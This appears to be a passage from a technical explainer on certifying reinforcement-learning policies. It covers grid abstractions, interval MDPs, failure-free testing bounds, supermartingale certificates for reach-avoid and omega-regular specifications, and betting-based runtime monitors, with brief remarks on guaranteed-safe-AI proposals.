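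A single successful run shows that the policy can do the task from that starting state, but it is very weak statistical evidence. If all an engineer knows is that one randomly chosen run succeeded, the 95% lower bound on the success probability is 0.05. Repeating the run may add no evidence, because if both the game and the policy are deterministic, a hundred runs of *Montezuma's Revenge* would be identical.

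Success also means success at the simulated task, which is simpler than the real one. The simulated rover picks a direction and jumps a random distance of up to 2 km, and only its landing point has a label, so it can jump across a narrow strip of unsafe ground without a recorded violation.

### Dividing the states into cells

Abstraction replaces the continuous system with a finite one. The engineer divides the state space into cells, bounds the probability of moving from each cell to every other, pairs the cells with the automaton states, and solves the finite model. The result applies to the real system only when combined with a bound on the error that the cells introduce.

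Suppose a robot moves along a one-metre track, and each move has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 cm. An engineer builds a finite model by dividing the track into 100 cells, each 1 cm wide, and treating the robot as if it were always at the centre of its cell. The true position is at most half a centimetre away, which changes the probability of any outcome of the next move by at most 0.02. If the policy takes the same action everywhere in a cell, and the edges of the labelled regions coincide with cell edges, these changes add up to at most 0.02N over N moves. For a task with a deadline of ten moves, a policy that succeeds with probability 0.93 in the finite model therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.73 on the track. After 50 moves the bound gives no information. Certifying a task of 100 moves to within 0.05 would require 4,000 cells.

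The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 cells per axis, a robot described by two coordinates needs 10⁴ cells. A drone described by three coordinates and three velocities needs 10¹², and storing one byte for each would take a terabyte. With 4,000 cells per axis, the drone would need about 4 × 10²¹. Each of these numbers must then be multiplied by the number of automaton states.

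Even the rover, with only two coordinates, is hard to abstract into a finite model. The Melas Chasma map covers 457 by 323 km, so 100 cells per axis would make each cell about 4.6 by 3.2 km. Whichever direction the rover jumps, it can't leave its cell in one jump of at most 2 km if it starts from the far side. The finite model doesn't record where the rover is within a cell, so the lower bound has to allow for it always being at the far side, which makes the guaranteed probability of reaching a target 0. Cells 200 m wide would allow progress, but there would be 3.7 million of them, or about 15 million pairs of a cell and a state of the four-state automaton. Hasanbeig and colleagues report in an appendix to the 2023 article that abstraction methods such as the FAUST² tool did not scale to their problem and did not find an optimal policy.

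They also tried a partition that grows during learning. It begins with one cell and adds another when the robot moves too far from the existing centres, so it creates no cells for places the robot never visits. But the program then runs ordinary Q-learning on the cells without bounding how much the transition probabilities vary inside each one, so the resulting finite table has no more of a guarantee than a network.

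### Intervals instead of one error for all cells

Adding up the worst error at every step gives too pessimistic a bound, because many cells are far from danger. An interval MDP instead gives each transition its own range of probabilities. Suppose a robot in the cell from 0 to 1 m tries to move 1 m to the right, with an error spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5 m, and everything beyond 2 m is forbidden. From the left half of the cell, it can't overshoot into the forbidden region. Across the right half, its chance of overshooting rises from 0 at the middle of the cell to 0.5 at the right edge, so the range for the whole cell is 0 to 0.5. Splitting the cell in the middle gives a left part with probability exactly 0 and a right part with a range of 0 to 0.5. Splitting the right part again gives ranges of 0 to 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.5.

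A program solves the interval MDP as in the finite-sample methods, but the probability ranges here come from not knowing where in the cell the robot is. The engineer can therefore narrow them by using smaller cells, but not by collecting more data. If the engineer also has to estimate the robot's motion from data, the ranges must cover both sources of uncertainty.

Over infinite runs, even a small range of possible transition probabilities can make the lower bound useless. If a robot's chance of entering C at each step is only known to lie between 0 and 0.001, the lower bound on the probability that it never enters C (□¬C) is 0. A positive bound requires a group of cells that the robot can reach and from which it provably never enters C, for instance because it can park there. This is one reason many abstraction methods only certify tasks with a deadline.

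Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply intervals to a trained neural policy. The policy chooses at random among finitely many actions, and the effect of each action follows known equations without noise. The program encloses a set of states in a polyhedron, uses mixed-integer optimisation to find the lowest and highest score that the network gives each action there, and computes ranges for the action probabilities from these scores. If a range is too wide, the program samples 1,000 states, looks for the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones, and splits the polyhedron. Bacci and Parker prove that the policy's probability of failing within k steps is at most the largest such probability in the interval MDP.

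The printed formula for the action probabilities contains an error that would make the bound unsafe. An action's highest probability comes from combining its highest score with the lowest scores of the other actions, but the formula uses one minus each of those lowest scores. For two actions with scores of exactly 0 and −3, the first has probability 0.95, but the formula gives an upper bound of 0.02.

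One benchmark is a cruise controller that must not hit the car ahead within seven steps. The rows differ only in the settings of the abstraction.

| Shape of the cells | Widest range allowed | Merges contained cells | Abstract states | Minutes | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 152 | 0.031 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | no | 24,184 | 176 | 0.040 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | yes | 3,063 | 30 | 0.12 |
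| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 29 | 0.62 |

An operator who saw only the last row might reject a controller that fails in at most 3.1% of cases. A high bound may come from a bad policy or just a coarse abstraction, and refining the cells is how to tell which. Within a three-hour limit, Bacci and Parker reached horizons of only 20 steps for a bouncing ball and six for a pendulum, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. The LCRL actors of 2020 were larger, with two layers of 400 units.

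Applying this method to LCRL would also require the equations of motion, which LCRL is designed to do without. An actor outputs a continuous action instead of a set of probabilities, so the program would have to bound the actions in each cell and then the states they lead to. It would also have to include random disturbances. The earlier *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by the same two researchers, covers controllers whose actions sometimes fail, but it uses only rectangular cells.

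### Learning the finite model

The finite model can also be learned. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) train networks that map continuous states to a finite set of codes and predict transitions between codes, then distil the neural policy into a simpler one that acts on the codes. A model checker can analyse this simpler policy on the learned model. The number of codes doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of state dimensions, as the number of cells in a grid does, because the networks can ignore differences between states that don't affect the outcome.

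However, this approach requires measuring the learned model's error. If the model's prediction for the next step is off by at most e in total probability, then a value between 0 and 1 with a discount of γ per step is off by at most γe/(1 − γ). With e = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.1. Without a discount or a deadline there is no such bound, because small errors add up over long runs, as they do in finite models.

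Sampling also estimates only the average error over the states that the policy visits. A model with an average error of 0.001 could be completely wrong in one state out of a thousand, and that state could be the edge of the crater. A guarantee based on average error is therefore weaker than one based on a bound for every cell, and the operator should know which kind a certificate uses.

The same researchers published a successor in 2023, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites both methods. The gap in LCRL itself remains open. Abate, Contro and colleagues write in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) that methods of this family lack formal guarantees for the policy actually trained, except possibly when states and actions are finite. The two remedies they name are finite abstraction and supermartingale certificates,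 the latter of which prove a bound without dividing the states into cells. Their theorems cover continuous states, but their experiments use a 20×20 grid.

### Testing a frozen policy

Testing needs neither equations nor cells, and the number of runs required does not depend on the number of state variables. As with a finite model, the engineer freezes the policy and counts how many independent runs succeed. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate the success rate to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, whether the policy is a table with ten entries or a network with a million weights.

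A policy that never fails in the test needs fewer runs. If its true failure rate is f, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − f)^n. This falls to 0.05 at

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because ln 20 is about 3. So 300 runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%. For one in a million, the engineer needs three million runs, which may be possible in a simulator but hardly on a real robot. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. As with the intervals in finite models, the engineer has to choose n in advance.

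For the cart-pole and crater policies, 200 successes in 200 runs imply a failure rate below about 1.5% under the test conditions. The Melas Chasma result is more precise, because even Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±0.01 for 18,202 independent runs. But that rate is an average over landing positions. About 218 runs failed, and if they all started in one corner of the map, a rover that lands there might fail every time. A map of where the failures occurred would be more useful to a mission planner than a more precise average.

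**Tests can check only finite runs.** The crater test can confirm that the rover visited all twelve points without falling in, but the cart-pole test cannot confirm its specification, which requires the cart to keep alternating and the pole to stay up forever. The 100% therefore refers to some finite version of the task, which a certificate should spell out, for example "visits each region ten times within 10,000 steps and never drops the pole". Perez and colleagues' test for infinite specifications, which looks for the set of states that a run keeps returning to, does not carry over directly, because a run in a continuous system may never return to exactly the same state.

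An engineer can extrapolate by assuming that the risk of a fall is the same at every step. If 200 runs of 10,000 steps each pass without a fall, that risk is below about 3 in two million per step. This bound still allows a fall about every 670,000 steps, and at that rate an infinite run would fail with probability 1. The assumption may also be false, for instance if the cart slowly drifts towards the end of the track.

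**Test runs must resemble real runs.** In the cart-pole tests, the pole is one metre long and starts within 0.05 radians of vertical. The results do not cover a longer pole or a harder push. If the engineer can limit how often untested conditions occur, they can adjust the bound to include them. Suppose the failure rate is below 1.5% under the tested conditions, and at most 5% of real runs fall outside them. Even if all of those fail, the overall failure rate is below 0.95 × 0.015 + 0.05, or about 6.4%. Most of this bound comes from the untested cases, so more runs of the same test would barely lower it.

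Each run also has to use an independent sample of the conditions that vary in deployment. An engineer who tests a rover 100 times on each of ten simulated terrains has 1,000 runs but only ten terrains. If all the runs succeed, the rover could still fail on as many as 26% of terrains at 95% confidence, even assuming that 100 runs are enough to reveal any terrain on which it would fail.

Retraining a policy invalidates its test results, because even a small change in the weights can flip the action near a boundary. The new policy needs new runs, and repeated testing raises the chance that at least one bound is false. If an engineer retrains a robot every week and tests each version at 95% confidence, two or three of the year's 52 bounds could be false. To have 95% confidence in all of them together, each test's error probability can be at most 0.05/52. The number of failure-free runs needed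 to show a failure rate below 1% then rises from 299 to 692 per week.

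## Proving a bound for a neural policy with a supermartingale

A proof can cover an infinite run, which no test can, but it needs a model of how the robot moves and how the noise behaves. With such a model, it may be enough to check a single step from every state. The check uses a function V that gives each state a number, roughly a measure of how much danger the robot is in. If V never rises on average from one step to the next, its values along a run form a supermartingale, which gives a bound for the whole run. The policy can be a neural network because the argument depends only on where its actions lead.

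### From one step to the whole run

Suppose the robot must reach a target before it enters an unsafe set. The engineer looks for a function V and a positive number ε with these properties:

- V is never negative, and it is at most v in every starting state.
- V is at least u everywhere in the unsafe set.
- From every state outside both sets, the expected value of V after one step is lower than its current value by at least ε.

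In the proof, each run stops when it enters either set. Let f be the probability that a run has entered the unsafe set within n steps. V is at least u in those runs and at least 0 in all others, so the average of V over all runs after n steps is at least f × u. That average started at v or less and has not risen, so f is at most v/u. This holds for every n, and therefore for runs of any length.

Requiring a decrease of at least ε at each step rules out runs that never end. Each step of an unfinished run lowers the supermartingale's average value by at least ε, and that average cannot drop below 0, so a run lasts at most v/ε steps on average. The robot therefore reaches the target first with probability at least 1 − v/u. Without this requirement, a robot that always waits would pass the check, as it would in a finite model without the ranks.

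For example, let a robot move along a line under a policy that steers it towards 0, so that its next position is

x′ = 0.5x + w,

where the noise w has mean 0 and variance 0.01. The robot starts within 0.2 of the origin, the target is everything within 0.12, and everything beyond 1 is unsafe. Take V = x². Its expected value after one step is 0.25x² + 0.01, so on average V changes by

0.01 − 0.75x².

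At the edge of the target this is 0.01 − 0.0108 = −0.0008, and further out V falls faster. With v = 0.04, u = 1 and ε = 0.0008, the robot reaches the target first with probability at least 0.96, in at most 50 steps on average.

The bound is loose because it uses only the mean and variance of the noise, so it has to hold for every distribution with that mean and variance. For example, suppose w is 1.2 or −1.2 with a total probability of 0.0069 and is 0 otherwise. A robot that starts at 0.2 then fails in about 0.7% of runs. With normally distributed noise, failure would take a jump of about nine standard deviations, which practically never happens. Using more information about the noise gives a better bound. For normal noise, V = x⁴ + 0.5x² proves a success probability of at least 0.985.

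Suppose the policy steers less firmly, so that the factor is 0.9 instead of 0.5. The average change in x² becomes 0.01 − 0.19x², which is positive for |x| between 0.12 and about 0.229. The proof fails because x² is the wrong function for this policy, though the policy may still be safe. Adding 0.02 to x² everywhere outside the target fixes the problem, because a step into the target then lowers V by an extra 0.02. With normal noise, the new V falls by at least 0.002 on average from every state outside the target, and the success probability is at least 1 − 0.06/1.02, or about 0.94.

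The certificate covers the run only until the robot reaches the target. Normal noise has no upper limit, so a robot that kept running under this policy would eventually pass 1 with probability 1, and no choice of V could prove that it stays safe forever.

### Training a network to be the certificate

Guessing a formula for V rarely works for systems with several variables. A common alternative is to represent V, like the policy, by a neural network and alternate between a learner, which proposes a candidate V, and a verifier, which tries to prove that the candidate meets the conditions.

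1. The learner samples states, simulates several noisy next steps from each, and adjusts the weights of V wherever a condition fails. It can adjust the policy at the same time.
2. The verifier divides the region outside the target into cells and computes an upper bound on the expected next value of V from the centre of each. A network's average output over the noise has no simple formula, so the verifier divides the noise into cells too and uses the highest V in each.
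3. The verifier checks that V falls at the centre by more than a margin that covers the rest of the cell.
4. If V does not fall at the centre, the verifier returns that state to the learner as a counterexample. If V falls there but by less than the margin, the verifier can split the cell.
5. The two programs repeat these steps until every cell passes or the time runs out.

The margin comes from Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be the constants of V, the policy and the equations of motion. A shift of d in the state changes the action by at most L_π d and the next state by at most L_f (1 + L_π) d. Adding the effects on the present and the next value of V gives a margin of

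L_V (1 + L_f (1 + L_π)) d,

where d is the greatest distance from the centre to any point in the cell.

In the example with factor 0.5, V = x² has a slope of at most 2 between −1 and 1, and its expected next value has a slope of at most 0.5, so a margin of 2.5d is enough. V falls by only 0.0008 at the edge of the target, which limits d there to about 0.0003. A uniform grid that fine would need about 2,600 cells. If the verifier splits cells only where needed, about 50 are enough, because V falls much faster farther from the target.

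Each cell has to pass the check only once, however long the robot runs, so these margins do not add up over time as the errors of a finite abstraction do. But the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues used such a loop for reach-avoid tasks in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (2023), testing it on three simulated systems with two state variables each. This approach had difficulty proving high success probabilities. To prove 0.999999, V has to be a million times larger in the unsafe set than at the start. If the unsafe set is 0.8 from the start, the average slope between them is about 1.25 million, so the cells have to be correspondingly small. Badings and colleagues (2025) therefore train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which rises by only 13.8 over the same distance,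 an average slope of about 17. They report proofs for probabilities as high as 0.999999.

### Specifications that never end

Reach-avoid proofs can be chained. If the robot reaches A safely with probability at least 0.99, and then reaches B safely from anywhere in A with probability at least 0.99, it completes both stages with probability at least 0.98. This works for a short list of stages but not for a task such as □◇A ∧ □◇B ∧ □¬C, which has infinitely many. With a bound of 0.96 per stage, the bound for 50 stages is 0.13, and for infinitely many it is 0.

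*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) avoids this by using one function for the risk over the entire run and others for progress. The risk function V₀ is at least 1 outside a region I of product states and does not rise on average inside I, so by the earlier argument the run leaves I with probability at most V₀(start). If runs that stay in I meet the specification with probability 1, the satisfaction probability is at least 1 − V₀(start).

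This method can handle the vehicle that circles between A and B and moves further from C on each lap. Its risk of sliding into C on lap n is 1/(n + 1)². Let I be everything outside C, and let V₀ be 1/(n + 1) at the start of lap n and 1 in C. The expected value after the lap is

1/(n + 1)² + (1 − 1/(n + 1)²) × 1/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 1),

so V₀ does not rise. It starts at 1/2, which proves a satisfaction probability of at least 1/2, the exact value.

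Abate and colleagues base the progress functions on a deterministic Streett automaton, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs of sets (F, G). A run is accepted if, for every pair, it visits G infinitely often or F only finitely often. Each pair gets its own non-negative function, which on average falls by at least ε in states that are in F but not G, may rise by a limited amount in G, and does not rise elsewhere. Since the function can't fall below zero and can rise on average only in G, a run can't keep visiting F forever without also returning to G.

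The running example needs one pair, in which F contains every state and G contains the states where the robot has just completed a round. Nothing can replenish the budget in a violation sink, so it would have to keep falling there. The sink must therefore lie outside I, and V₀ accounts for the risk of entering it.

In one example from the 2025 paper, a random walk starts at 10, rises by 1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise falls by 1, and stops if it reaches 0. It reaches 0 with probability (49/51)¹⁰, or about 0.670. With I limited to numbers below 50, the certificate proves a lower bound of 0.62. The bound rises to 0.66 when I is extended to numbers below 100, and to 0.6702 when it is extended to numbers below 200. The same method also gives upper bounds, because subtracting a lower bound for the negated formula from 1 gives an upper bound for the original. For a similar walk that starts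 at 50, Abate and colleagues prove that the probability of eventually staying at 100 or above without ever dropping below 10 is between 0.80 and 0.81.

*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) develops a related method for limit-deterministic automata, the kind that LCRL uses. Such an automaton can have several jumps, and the certificate has to use the same jump for risk and for progress. Otherwise an engineer could prove that the run avoids rejection if the automaton waits and that it makes progress if the automaton jumps, although no run does both.

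Their risk function is negative at the start and has to stay below 0. If it starts at η or lower, falls by at least ε per step on average, and its change in one step always lies in a range of width M, it stays below 0 forever with probability at least

1 − exp(8ηε/M²).

In the paper's example, η = −8, ε = 5/32 and M = 1, which gives a probability bound of 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.99995. The exponential makes high probabilities easier to prove, but the limit on one-step changes rules out many functions when the noise is normally distributed.

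Both groups search for certificates by writing each function as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and passing the conditions to a solver. The first three rows of the table are from Abate and colleagues and the last two from Henzinger and colleagues. Every system has a single variable.

| Task | Polynomial degree | Proved probability | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 0 (true value 0.670) | 2 | 0.380 to 0.671 | 9 |
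| Reach 0 (true value 0.670) | 5 | 0.621 to 0.671 | 88 |
| Reach 100 before falling below 10 | 5 | 0.807 to 0.880 | 59 |
| Keep returning to x ≤ 0, no controller | 1 | at least 0.9999 | 27 |
| Keep returning to x ≤ 0, controller also found | 1 | at least 0.9999 | 5 |

Henzinger and colleagues chose 0.9999 as the probability for the program to prove, so it doesn't show how close the bound is to the true probability. More importantly, these programs also require the policy to be a polynomial, and a neural network usually isn't one. In May 2026, Abate and colleagues wrote in their paper on value functions that no data-driven method yet existed for finding supermartingale certificates for this whole class of specifications.

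### What a completeness theorem promises

If a function falls by at least ε per step, a run lasts at most v/ε steps on average. But some systems meet their specification with probability 1 and still take infinitely long on average. *Complete ω-regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a casino that lends money. The gambler bets on a fair coin while solvent, and on a coin slightly biased against them while in debt. With probability 1, the gambler eventually falls into debt and stays there. But the expected time until they first fall into debt is infinite, so no function that falls by at least a fixed amount per step can prove that they end up permanently in debt.

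For each pair, their solution adds a region J from which the chance of ever returning to F is below some fixed number less than 1. In the casino example, F is solvency and J is debt. A run that kept entering J and returning to F would have to make that return infinitely many times, which has probability 0. The proof must then show that, with probability 1, a run in I always reaches G or J again or leaves I. Some rules for proving this do not require the function to fall by a fixed amount on average. For a solvent gambler, wealth plus one is a suitable function because it does not rise on average and each toss has a 1/2 chance of lowering it by 1.

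Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues prove that these rules are complete for systems with countably many states. If the system meets the specification with probability 1, there are functions that pass all the checks. If it does so with probability p, there are functions for every positive δ that give a lower bound of at least p − δ on that probability.

The theorem proves that these functions exist, but not that anyone can find them. The proof sets V₀ in each state to the true probability of leaving I, which is the sort of quantity the engineer is trying to bound. The functions may not be polynomials or fit in a small network, and Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues leave open how to construct them automatically. When a search fails, the engineer doesn't know whether the policy is bad or the search was inadequate.

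The division into regions I and J works for continuous states, but the complete rules for explicit functions cover only countable state spaces, which excludes a robot with a real-valued position. The theorem also covers only systems whose policy is already fixed, and whether a similar decomposition exists for MDPs is an open question.

### Value functions as certificates

The value function that LCRL learns during training cannot also serve as the progress function, because a progress function has to fall and the value function can stay constant. LCRL discounts only rewarded steps, so a policy that satisfies the specification with probability 1 has the same return, r_p/(1 − η), from every state it visits.

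An ordinary discount at every step supplies the missing slope. Fix the policy, give a reward of 1 at each step in G and 0 elsewhere, and let U be the resulting value function with discount γ. Outside G, U(s) = γ E[U(s′)], so the expected next value is U(s)/γ, which is higher than U(s) whenever U(s) is positive. No return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the function

W = 1/(1 − γ) − U

is never negative, and it falls on average outside G.

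In their paper on value functions, Abate and colleagues prove that W certifies infinitely many visits to G if the policy reaches G with probability 1 from every state in an invariant region and the expected time to reach G is at most some number H throughout that region. Under these conditions, W falls by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step. This version suits policies trained by LCRL with a single accepting set, since the reward depends only on the automaton. The engineer would train the policy with LCRL, freeze it, then compute a second value function for the proof.

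For general Streett pairs they offer two reward designs. One also rewards states from which the run will never visit F or G again, but the engineer rarely knows which states those are. The other gives a reward in G and a penalty in states that are in F but not G, and discounts only those steps. It needs only the specification, but the reward has to exceed the penalty by a factor of at least

(γ^−(H+1) − 1)/(1 − γ),

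where H now limits the expected number of visits to F before the next visit to G. For H = 7 and γ = 0.99 this factor is 8.4, so a reward of 10 and a penalty of 1 are enough.

They tested both designs in a 20×20 maze in which a robot moves as intended with probability 2/3 and otherwise slips to one side. For each of eight specifications, they compared a policy that satisfies it with probability 1 to one that does not. Solving the value equations exactly gave valid certificates for all the satisfying policies and none of the others, and PRISM confirmed which policies satisfied their specifications with probability 1. One specification was the running formula, with holes as C. The policy that did not satisfy it with probability 1 still satisfied it with probability 0.83, but this method gives no bound for that policy because both theorems require success with probability 1. A bound would also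 need a region I and a risk function V₀.

A neural network only approximates the value function, and the check is sensitive to errors. If every learned value is within a relative error of δ, the values are sure to rise on average outside G only if

δ < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

At γ = 0.99, the permitted error is about 0.5%. Bozkurt and colleagues' rule also discounts unrewarded steps, so its values have the right shape, but at their setting of γ = 0.99999 the permitted error is 0.0005%. Few networks are likely to be that accurate in every state. A less accurate one might still pass, and if a sound verifier confirms the conditions for W, the proof is valid wherever W came from. Learned values may therefore be a good first guess for the learner-verifier loop. Abate and colleagues leave experiments with neural networks and continuous states to future work.

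### When the model is wrong

A certificate applies only to the equations that the verifier used. In the example with factor 0.5, V = x² stops falling at the edge of the target if the noise variance is 0.0108 instead of 0.01, so a standard deviation about 4% higher than assumed invalidates the proof.

Wrong labels can also invalidate a bound. If the unsafe region really begins at 0.9 instead of 1, V is only 0.81 there, and the guaranteed probability drops from 0.96 to about 0.95. This drop is small, but a forbidden region missing from the map could make the certificate worthless.

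The engineer can allow for known uncertainty by having the verifier check the worst case over a range, such as variances from 0.009 to 0.0105. If the range comes from data, the bound holds only with the confidence level of that range. The verifier must also be sound. It needs an upper bound on the expected value, which an average over sampled noise does not provide, and it must account for rounding errors and for noise that carries the robot off the grid.

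In October 2026, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, proposed watching for violations after deployment. A single rise in V proves nothing, since noise can cause one even if the certificate is valid. Their monitor therefore gathers evidence by betting. It starts with a wealth of 1, and before each step it stakes part of its wealth on V changing by more than the certificate allows. The score for the step is the excess, scaled so that it is never below −1, and a stake of λ multiplies the wealth by

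1 + λ × score.

As long as the certificate's condition holds, no betting strategy can raise the wealth on average, so the wealth is also a supermartingale. By the same argument as for the robot, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. A monitor that raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of giving a false alarm, however long it runs.

The betting strategy affects only how quickly the monitor detects a real violation. Giacobbe and colleagues compared strategies that predict the next score by weighting all remembered steps equally, giving more weight to recent steps, or giving more weight to steps in nearby states. The last three columns give the number of runs, out of 50, in which the monitor raised an alarm.

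| Change in the deployed system | Steps violating the certificate | All steps | Recent steps | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Linear controller, 5% feedback loss | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
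| Linear controller, 20% feedback loss | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Looking at nearby states helps when the certificate fails in only part of the state space, because steps elsewhere would otherwise hide the violation. But small violations are hard to detect even when they occur at every step, as the 5% feedback loss shows. Giacobbe and colleagues also took 16 neural controllers and their certificates from Badings and colleagues and monitored them under modified dynamics. The strategy based on nearby states raised an alarm in 43% of runs and the other two in about 11%. In the runs without an alarm, the monitor may have missed a violation or the certificate may still have held.

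The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence of safety, particularly early on. For the building with a 12% heating loss, the median delay before an alarm was 732 observations. With a delay that long, a robot that crashes within 100 steps would crash before the alarm.

An alarm doesn't always mean the task is failing either. In an example from the paper, a robot climbs a hill in steps of 0.01 and slips back by the same distance with probability 0.25, so its distance to the target shrinks by 0.005 per step on average. If a steep section raises the chance of slipping to 0.35, the average decrease there is only 0.003. The certificate's original claim is then false, but the robot will still reach the target with probability 1.

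### The scale reached so far

The published examples described here for full temporal specifications are random walks in one variable and a maze with 400 cells. Proofs for reach-avoid tasks with neural policies have mostly covered systems with two to four state variables. The simulated rover in the LCRL experiments has two coordinates and only two groups of sites to visit in Melas Chasma, so a two-stage proof may be feasible. A drone with three coordinates and three velocities has six state variables, more than most of the systems certified this way.

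Proposals for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees would require far more. The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues published in 2024 calls for a world model that describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves a bound. The Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency helped fund both the 2025 work by Abate and colleagues and the completeness result.

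The example of the robot on the line has simple versions of all these components: the equation for x′, the labels for the target and the unsafe set, and the check of each cell. For an AI system that advises a government or runs a power grid, the world model would have to include people and institutions, and nobody knows the distribution of their "noise", a problem that faster verifiers would not solve.
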